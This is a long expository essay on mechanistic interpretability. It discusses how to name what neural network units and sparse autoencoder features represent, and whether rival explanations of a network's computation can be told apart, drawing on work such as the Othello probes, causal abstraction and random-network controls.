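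The same active region usually fits several descriptions, so inspecting the regions ourselves instead of relying on a list of concepts may not identify the one a layer represents. Räz suggests that the network may represent what we call an aeroplane as a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this to W. V. Quine's argument about translation, in which a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which.

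Naming what a unit represents is easier than the comparison with Quine's rabbit suggests. We can show the network a steel pipe, or an aeroplane with a matt black hull, and see how the unit responds, but we can't show anyone a rabbit without its undetached parts. Better examples seem able to reduce most uncertainty about names in interpretability. Where rival names predict the same responses to every input, as in Quine's case, someone who only wants to predict the network's behaviour has little reason to care which name is correct.

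Feature visualisation doesn't require a list of candidate concepts. Olah and colleagues start from an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels, by the same sort of gradual optimisation that trains a network, until a chosen unit is as active as possible. Without constraints, this often produces images that mean nothing to people, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking ones. These constraints may put structure into the image that the unit doesn't respond to. Räz points out that the bad lot problem also returns, because the search may stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

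Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a single unit for which three runs of this method gave cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. He also doubts that the most extreme image is a fair sample of what a unit normally responds to.

In Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors, the user chooses the concept. For example, she might collect images of basketballs and a set of random images, then train a linear probe to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a layer. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary. She then measures how the network's output changes when she moves activations slightly along that vector. Kim and colleagues found that an image network relied on gender when it classified aprons.

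Here the examples define the concept. Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball". The user can correct this particular problem by adding other orange objects, such as traffic cones, to the counterexamples, but only if she thinks to do so. Räz agrees that being able to choose any examples helps determine what the vector means.

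### Are human concepts in single units?

Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions resemble Harding's requirements of information and use. Freiesleben argues that single units mostly fail to meet them.

In network dissection, a unit counted as a concept detector if its overlap score was above 4%, and the best examples Bau and colleagues showed reached 30%. ResNet had the most detectors, but only a small fraction of its units passed the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. As many as 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers later removed units, accuracy on the affected classes fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

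The 30% score reflects more overlap than it seems to, since two regions of equal size score 30% when they share about 46% of their area. At 4% they share less than 8%, so the complaint about the threshold is still justified. Freiesleben also infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but this is a guess. If many units do the same job, removing a few may have hardly any effect even though removing all of them would do severe harm.

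His conclusion applies only to single units. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that humans don't use, and may spread both kinds over many units. Networks also don't need specialised units to work well. Leavitt and Morcos found that training a network to avoid units that respond selectively to one class can improve its accuracy.

The unit that gave cat heads, car fronts and bees is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that look unrelated. Superposition would explain why such units exist. Suppose a layer with two units has to encode three properties, A, B and C, and gives each its own direction:

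| Property present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a property, a later unit measures how far the activation lies along that property's direction and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both are read at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and all three readings are 0. So the scheme works well only if the properties rarely occur together. It also has the drawback that unit 1 responds to all three properties.

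We can't infer superposition from a polysemantic unit, though. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. The simplest is that the layer represents properties along directions that are at right angles but not aligned with its units. If two units compute $a + b$ and $a - b$, each responds to both properties, but the units represent only two properties in two dimensions, and neither property interferes with the other.

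### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the meaningful directions don't line up with the units, we have to find them some other way. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of activations. For an activation $h$, its encoder computes a list of numbers $z$, usually much longer than $h$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$h \approx b + Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, $b$ is a fixed offset, and each entry of $z$ gives the amount of one direction to add. Training minimises the average of

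$$\lVert h - (b + Dz)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. In the second, $\Omega$ penalises large or numerous entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

The layer with three properties illustrates why sparsity matters. Let $b$ be zero and let the columns of $D$ be the directions for A, B and C. When A and B are present, $z = (1, 1, 0)$ rebuilds the activation exactly. So does $(2, 2, 1)$, because the three directions add up to zero, but the penalty favours $(1, 1, 0)$. If all three properties had been present with strengths 2, 2 and 1, the penalty would still have favoured $(1, 1, 0)$, which would have been wrong. The method therefore assumes, without testing it, that few properties are present at a time.

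*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions. An autoencoder that kept 20 entries for each activation recovered 98.4% of the directions, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. Nobody knows the true directions in a language network, or whether a true set exists, so researchers can't choose the number of entries by comparing the recovered directions with the true ones.

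Even a good dictionary may divide concepts in unhelpful ways. It may spread one concept over several entries (splitting), or a specialised entry may represent part of what a general entry would otherwise cover (absorption). Suppose one entry is active on plural nouns and another only on the word "children". The "children" direction can include whatever marks the word as plural, so the general entry can stay at zero on that word, which reduces the penalty. A researcher who had labelled the general entry "plural noun" might conclude that the network did not represent "children" as plural, even though the "children" entry included that information.

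### What a label's score measures

The directions an autoencoder finds, called features, come unlabeled. In the usual automated procedure, a language model is given passages on which a feature was highly active and writes a description to serve as its label. A second model uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the label's score is the proportion of correct predictions.

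How accurately a label predicts when a feature is active depends heavily on which inactive passages are in the test. If a feature is active only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and we test it on 50 such passages and 50 random ones, the labels "Golden Gate Bridge", "bridges" and "San Francisco landmarks" could all score 100%. If we replace the 50 random passages with 25 about other bridges and 25 about other San Francisco landmarks, "Golden Gate Bridge" still scores 100%, but the other two labels drop to 75%.

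Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence for a label in this spirit. A label that rests on a few selected examples has weak support. It has moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new examples, both active and inactive, and stronger support if it also survives deliberately difficult ones and doesn't fit similar features equally well. (Labels can also score well on networks with random weights, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries.)

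Even the strongest support concerns when the feature is active, not what the network does with it. A label can instead describe a feature's effect on the text that the network writes, and researchers test such labels by editing entries of $z$. If they replace the activation with $b + Dz'$, where $z'$ is the edited list, they also delete everything the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, and the output may change for that reason alone. Adding only the difference avoids this:

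$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

The survey's assessment of sparse autoencoders is mixed. In a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language, adding the average difference between activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent edit made with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the researcher already knows which property she is looking for, and think autoencoders are more useful when she wants a reusable vocabulary for discovering properties she hadn't thought of.

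Single units also remain candidates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the units in a language network's feed-forward blocks give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. This weakens one reason for preferring the autoencoder's directions, but it doesn't refute Freiesleben, because the units in a sparse description need not correspond to human concepts.

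### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The best-known example of a finding that changed when someone changed the labels comes from a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of the squares played, in order. It was never given the board or the rules, but it learned to choose legal moves almost without error.

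Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong less than 2% of the time. The researchers also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output was a different board, and the network's predictions mostly changed to moves legal on the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

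In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes were now over 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding a vector along the probe's direction to change a disc from "mine" to "yours" also changed the predicted moves as expected, about as reliably as the more complicated edits had.

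| Disc belongs to | Player to move | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

This is the XOR problem again, with whose disc it is and whose turn it is as the two inputs. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them to get the colour. If it does, the probe itself supplies some of the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues attributed to the network's format. They were right that colour was available, but wrong to infer from a linear probe's failure that the network kept the board in a nonlinear form, because they had trained that probe to predict colour rather than whose disc it was.

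Testing the probes only when Black was about to move would reveal no difference between the two sets of labels, because "mine" and "black" refer to the same discs on those boards. So more varied examples could settle this case, as they could the case of the shiny tube.

The new label, "mine", may still need improvement because it suggests a player with a side, while the network predicts both players' moves. "Same colour as the next disc" describes the evidence without implying a side. On most turns, "opposite colour to the last disc" fits equally well. The two descriptions differ when a player has no legal move and must pass, so researchers could compare them using positions after a pass.

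*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a later post from 2024, examines how the network computes the board state. It reports that many units apply rules to small groups of squares, and that the network combines a large number of them without a compact procedure for the whole board. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat Othello networks as a testbed and ask that conclusions from them stay within that scope. A researcher can compute a complete list of correct states for every board position, but no such list exists for truth or danger.

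### Something that does the work of a concept

A network that uses a patchwork of local rules to get the board right nearly every time may have a concept of the board, or only something that stands in for one. Florian Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks develop functional concept proxies. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like the ones concepts give people, but that fail in some circumstances, in ways that show they were only proxies.

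His standard for a concept is modest and doesn't require language. He borrows an example from Elisabeth Camp, in which a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third as a threat. The first dog seems to combine representations of individuals with representations of what they are like, and to recombine them as circumstances change. Concepts must also be usable when what they represent is absent, and open to revision through experience. Newen and Bartels add that having one concept requires having others. To have the concept of red, an animal needs a contrasting colour and at least two properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with either colour. They base this on the parrot Alex, who could answer whether two unfamiliar objects were the same or different in colour or in shape.

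By this standard, showing that a layer represents the concept of an aeroplane takes more than finding a direction that is active whenever there is an aeroplane. We would also want to know whether the network can combine the concept with other properties, and whether the direction is still active for a crashed aeroplane or a child's drawing of one. Li and colleagues' edits that produced impossible boards are evidence of this sort, because the network had to apply what it had learned about legal moves to arrangements of discs that cannot occur in a game.

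Boge has further reasons for caution, including the lack of evidence that current networks are conscious, since he thinks conscious experience sometimes contributes to what concepts explain. A reader who doesn't share that view can still use the distinction between concepts and proxies. The label "aeroplane" will predict a proxy's behaviour on ordinary photographs, so a high score for the label doesn't show whether we have found a concept or a proxy, but we can tell them apart by looking at the failures.

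A proxy can also track something useful that people have no word for. Boge calls a network "Actually Smart Hans" if it succeeds by finding a real pattern that its users can't recognise. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners. In machine learning, a "Clever Hans" network is one that succeeds by picking up on a quirk of its data. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts them well but which people don't use, probably because shape is easier to see. Network dissection could only mislabel a unit that detects this texture or leave it unlabelled.

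### Does the network represent impossibility?

Some of the concepts that people want to attribute to a layer are abstract, which makes the alternatives harder to identify. For example, "Paris is in Spain" is false but describes something possible, whereas "The square is a circle" describes something impossible. A probe that separates the second sentence from ordinary true ones might be detecting impossibility, falsehood, or just an odd combination of words.

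*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studies four categories of event. Probable events are possible and commonplace, such as chilling a drink with ice, and improbable ones are possible but not commonplace. Impossible events, such as chilling a drink with fire, conflict with the causal principles people rely on. Inconceivable ones, such as chilling a drink with yesterday, contain a conceptual error that prevents us from even asking whether they are possible. Without the distinction between impossible and inconceivable events, we couldn't tell a detector of impossibility from a detector of nonsense.

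The press has made stronger claims about such work. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes experiments that compared activations for pairs of sentences from different categories in networks including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Its headline includes the answer "on a basic level, they do". If activations differ between sentences about improbable events and sentences about impossible ones, the network distinguishes the sentences. To call this understanding, we would at least have to rule out simpler explanations, such as differences in how often the words occur together.

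Yoon Pyo Lee (2026) is more careful in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. He took 17 philosophical cases, including the square circle, the liar sentence ("This sentence is false") and the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced over time. For each case he wrote the standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent sentence on the same topic, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". He asked Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to classify each of the 85 sentences as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, and recorded its activations just before it answered.

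The network's answers were poor. It gave the expected label 55.3% of the time and answered "paradox" for 58 of the 85 sentences, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent sentences. It was 82.4% accurate at separating coherent sentences from the rest, but always answering "not coherent" would have been 80% accurate.

A linear probe did better, with balanced accuracy for coherence peaking at 0.79 in layer 18. Lee kept all five versions of a case together when he divided the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a case from training. Classifiers that used only the sentence's length, or its words and letter sequences, scored between 0.49 and 0.54. When Lee trained the probe to predict the network's own classification instead, it reached 0.92, but this figure is fragile because the network had classified only 12 sentences as coherent.

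Lee reports that the information was absent at the embedding and grew through the layers. Its absence may not mean much, because he read the activation at the last token of the prompt. If every prompt ended with the same token, that token's embedding would be the same for all 85 sentences, whatever they described.

Lee also used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries, of which about 11 were active on a typical prompt. One feature was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on nothing else, which is too few to justify calling it a paradox feature. He chose the features using the same data he displayed them on, and he declines to name them.

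He also declines to say that the network represents impossibility. He imposed the categories himself, and a liar sentence doesn't fail in the same way as a square circle, but the network doesn't distinguish between them. He made no interventions, so the probe may have found something that doesn't affect the network's output. He wrote all the coherent sentences as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between them and the rest. He suggests that the network registers a broad disturbance, something like "this statement resists an ordinary coherent reading".

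That seems about as much as the evidence allows, and perhaps slightly more, because the 85 sentences have no category for statements that are false but possible. To show that falsehood and impossibility have separate directions, a researcher would need true, false and impossible statements on the same topics. She could train one probe on truth using only possible statements, train another on possibility, and test whether each is unaffected by the property the other detects. Even if the two directions were at right angles, the one for impossibility might actually represent nonsense, so she would also need inconceivable sentences.

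### Better evidence for a name

Räz proposes combining methods systematically and using synthetic data, and thinks this would partly overcome the problem. Feature visualisation could suggest "shiny tube" when network dissection has only "aeroplane" on its list, and we could then compare a concept vector trained on pipes with one trained on aeroplanes. Combining methods helps to the extent that their weaknesses differ, but they all depend on a person to recognise or supply the concept at some point.

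With synthetic data, the researcher can separate properties that nearly always occur together in photographs, for example by generating aeroplanes in every colour and material. She then knows exactly how the generated images differ from one another. But they may differ from photographs in ways that the network can detect but she can't see, so it makes sense to check that the network still classifies the synthetic aeroplanes correctly.

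A contrast set does something similar, using groups of inputs that differ in the property named by the label and as little else as possible. What to hold fixed depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should still respond when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word needn't. Lee recommends minimal pairs in which coherent and incoherent sentences play the same role in the experiment, and artificial worlds whose rules appear in the prompt. If one of those rules is that fire cools drinks, a feature for impossibility should stop responding to a drink chilled with fire, but a feature for odd combinations of words should probably keep responding.

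These remedies help us choose between names we already have, but Räz suggests a reason why those names may not be enough. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour vocabularies of different languages are close to the best possible compromise between accuracy and a small number of categories. Speakers of a language with few colour words use each one for a wider range of colours. If a single word covers everything that English speakers call green or blue, then "green" is a bad translation, even though it fits many of the examples. A network also has limited capacity and its own task, so its categories may likewise have different boundaries from ours, and we may have to look at the whole set of them to see where one ends.

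Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words, both for human concepts they want to teach a network and for the network's concepts they need to learn. They demonstrated the first by teaching a language network a new word that controls the length of its replies. Teaching the network was the easier direction, since people already understand length. A word for a category that only the network uses would have to pass a harder test, in which people who had learned the word from examples could predict how the network will respond to inputs that neither they nor the network had seen.

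## Can the same evidence support incompatible explanations?

A label describes one direction or unit. To explain how a network does something, a researcher also has to say how the parts work together, and two incompatible accounts of this may pass all the same tests.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, together with the assumptions, allows only one value for it. Suppose we know that $y = (p + q)x$, and we observe that $y$ is always five times $x$. Then $p + q$ must be 5, but $p$ and $q$ could be 2 and 3, or 4 and 1. The sum is identifiable, but $p$ and $q$ individually are not. All the pairs that add up to 5 form an equivalence class, a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well.

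Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. Philosophers of science call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The paper's example is classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations seem to describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

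Underdetermination is temporary if an experiment that nobody has done yet would decide between the rival explanations, and permanent if they predict the same result for every possible experiment. Interpretability researchers should be good at removing the temporary kind, because they can experiment on a network freely.

### Two ways to compute XOR

We can describe XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$":

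$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } a \text{ AND } b)$$

The formulas agree on all four inputs, so we can't tell from a network's outputs which one it follows. Jurafsky and Martin's network follows the "not both" formula. Its second hidden unit is $a$ AND $b$, and its first unit counts the ones, so it is above zero exactly when $a$ OR $b$ is true. Another network of the same size follows the "without" formula:

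$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad y = g_1 + g_2$$

| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden layer of the counting network $(h_1, h_2)$ | Hidden layer of the subtracting network $(g_1, g_2)$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The hidden layers show that the two networks compute their outputs differently. The counting network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activation, so its output can't depend on which of the two inputs was on. The subtracting network gives those two pairs different activations but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same one, so its output can't depend on whether $a$ OR $b$ is true.

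Patching gives a consistent result. If we copy the first hidden unit's activation from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0), the counting network's output doesn't change, because the activation is the same in both runs. In the subtracting network, the copy leaves both hidden units at zero, and the output falls from 1 to 0, as the "without" formula predicts.

These networks are easy to tell apart because each discards information that the other uses. A wider layer might distinguish all four inputs and contain every intermediate value from both formulas. A probe would then find both calculations, and only interventions could show which one the output depends on.

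### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates such as XOR. Each network had only two hidden layers of two to five units, so they could search almost exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

The first step of the circuit-first search was to look for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. The second was to look for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The algorithm-first search started from a formula, and the next step was to look for units that behave like the formula's intermediate values under patching.

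For one XOR network with three units in each hidden layer, a circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. An algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to match them to units that passed every test, including perfect matches for both. Between networks with two units per layer and networks with five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

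(Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, though not below one. A larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.)

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list everything the algorithm-first search found. Of 56 formulas, four matched the network, and two of those are

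$$\text{NOT}(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ AND } (a \text{ OR } b) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{NOT}\big((a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR NOT}(a \text{ OR } b)\big)$$

By a standard rule of logic, these are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values, and they match the same units. The other two formulas also combine $a$ OR $b$ with $a$ AND $b$, but they repeat a step. None of the four formulas uses "$a$ AND NOT $b$".

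The circuit-first search also inflates the count by counting interpretations separately when no input can distinguish them. In one circuit from the same network, the first hidden layer computes NAND (not both) and NOR (neither). A unit in the next layer counts as "NAND or NOR" in one interpretation and as a copy of NAND in another. These would differ only if NAND were 0 while NOR was 1, which would require both inputs to be on and off at once.

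Some of the disagreement is real, however. Other interpretations of that circuit swap the functions of the two units, so that the one that computed NAND computes NOR and vice versa. This is possible because activations can take more than two values, and an interpretation has to sort them into the two values of a logic gate. In the counting network, $h_1$ is 0, 1 or 2. If we set the threshold between 0 and 1, the unit computes OR, and if we set it between 1 and 2, the unit computes AND. We can't choose between these thresholds by looking at $h_1$ alone.

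### When does an algorithm describe a network?

The test in the algorithm-first search comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The theory requires that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the system. For networks, researchers usually check this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches applied to both the network and the algorithm.

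We can match $h_2$ in the counting network to $a$ AND $b$ in the "not both" formula. We then run both on (1, 1), but with this value copied from a run on (0, 1). In the formula, $a$ OR $b$ is still 1 and $a$ AND $b$ becomes 0, so the answer is 1. In the network, the hidden layer becomes (2, 0) and the output is 2. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the two agree, as they do on all 32 patches of this kind (four inputs to run on, four to copy from, and two units). The formula's interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%.

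If we compare the exact outputs instead, 6 of the 32 patches fail, and a better description would be "count the ones, subtract two if both are on, and don't go below zero". So whether "not both" passes depends partly on how precisely we read the output.

The algorithm's variables needn't correspond to single units. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and Wu's groups disagreed about, rotates the space of activations, patches along some of the new axes, and rotates back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, not just a rotation. They prove that, under some fairly mild assumptions, if we allow every reversible map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer gives a different activation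 to each input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's result for that input, and store it along a new axis. After the patch, the reverse map can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs all of the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce outputs.

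The counting network doesn't satisfy the first assumption, and the result fails for it. Under the "without" formula, copying $a$ AND NOT $b$ from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0) should change the output to 0. But the two runs have the same hidden activation, so patching that layer from one run to the other can't change the output, whatever map we use.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible networks. In one task, a network receives four short vectors and has to determine whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With rotations, two plausible algorithms fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, which would normally count as evidence about where the network computes the equalities. With the more flexible maps, the difference disappeared. The most complex maps even achieved over 80% accuracy on a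 network with random weights.

In the other task, the one with Mary and John, a language network has to work out who receives the milk. The flexible maps reached 100% on language networks with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that perform the task.

There are limits to what training can find. A third algorithm for the vector task, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every map, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, when Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. We'd expect this of a lookup table, which has no entries for new names.

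### Can a rock compute?

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract computer with a limited number of states. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, no two exactly alike. We can label the first with the automaton's first state, the next with its second, and so on. Under this labelling, the rock carries out the whole computation. John Searle suggested soon afterwards that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. If they are right, we learn nothing about an object from being told that it computes something.

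The usual reply, which Chalmers and others developed, is that labelling one run isn't enough. A system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states given different input, and nobody has shown that the rock would.

The same reply doesn't work against Sutter and colleagues, because interchange interventions already test what would happen with different values. In this respect their result is more troubling than Putnam's, although it covers fewer systems, since a rock doesn't take sentences as input and enter a different state for each one. Chalmers also required that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the object. The flexible maps meet this requirement only after mixing all of a layer's units. Forbidding such mixing would also rule out ordinary directions, which are mixtures of units too.

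### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. A random network is a useful test because we know it has learned nothing. In the paper's own example, a simple probe on the activations of a randomly initialised BERT predicts whether a film review is positive with better than chance accuracy.

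The usual correction for running many tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with, because the information may really be in the activations. A random network still tends to give different words different activations, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative, so a probe can beat chance even on a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing the probe with the same probe on a randomised network.

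Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those networks with random weights. They labelled the features with the usual automated procedure and scored each label by how well it picked out the words that activate the feature. At the largest size, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The scores fell to near chance only when they replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

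This suggests that the autoencoders mostly found features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few throughout. "Active on the word 'lion'" may be a true label for a feature of a random network. It would be a mistake to infer from the label's high score that the network had learned something, because comparing the variety of tokens would have shown a difference between the trained and random networks.

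### Dictionaries that change

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the directions that the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations about equally well, each accounting for about 71% of the variation, but one had recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. We couldn't have told from the quality of the reconstruction which autoencoder had found the most true directions.

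Korznikov and colleagues used a real language network to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed, or nearly fixed, some weights at random values. The restricted versions did almost as well on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

This result is a little less damaging than it sounds, because even the restricted autoencoders could learn something. In the mildest restriction, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Under that rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which leaves plenty of room to learn. In the stricter versions, the autoencoder still learned either its directions or when to use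 them.

The dictionary's size also affects what it contains. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine entries, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though its entries hide the separation between colour and shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports signs of the same effect in practice. When a second autoencoder was trained on the directions in a large dictionary, an "Einstein" entry split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained entries with information that smaller ones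 had missed.

Even two dictionaries of the same size may differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. In a small language network, 42% of features were shared, compared with only 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. When they trained nine dictionaries for the small network, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Results were more stable with an older type of autoencoder, smaller dictionaries, or longer training.

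Two dictionaries with different entries can both be right, since each may be an incomplete list of things that are really there. They contradict each other if someone claims that each list is complete, or concludes from a missing entry that the network lacks the concept. "Blue" and "blue square" are more like rival explanations, because they give different accounts of what the parts are. An experiment could help decide between them. If changing the "blue" part of an activation has the same effect on later layers for squares, circles and triangles, that is evidence that the network handles colour separately from shape.

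### Choosing among the survivors

One response, suggested by Sutter and colleagues, is to allow only linear maps if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their largest language network, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only as the network learned the task, so this restriction excludes the absurd cases. But then we can't discover information in other formats or treat the map's success as independent evidence that the format is linear. The restriction also doesn't leave just one explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched formulas directly to units, without a rotation, and still found many matches.

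It seems better to require that a map work on new kinds of input, such as names it wasn't trained on. This excludes lookup tables without assuming any format. However, the answer is never final, because a map that works for a thousand new names could fail for the next.

Another response is to prefer the better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network's learned structure contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. On their definition, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer; matching the outputs is not enough. This rules out the "without" formula for the counting network. But we have to choose a mapping to say that "$a$ OR $b$ is 1" matches "$h_1$ is 2", so the definition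 doesn't solve the original problem.

A companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi evaluates methods by their explanatory virtues, qualities such as simplicity that make one explanation better than another when both fit the data. Simplicity is a good reason to reject a map that amounts to a lookup table. It's less convincing in close cases, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra node. Networks also don't necessarily learn what people find simple. The Othello network seems to use a large collection of local rules, even though the rules of the game would be the shortest description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they rely on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

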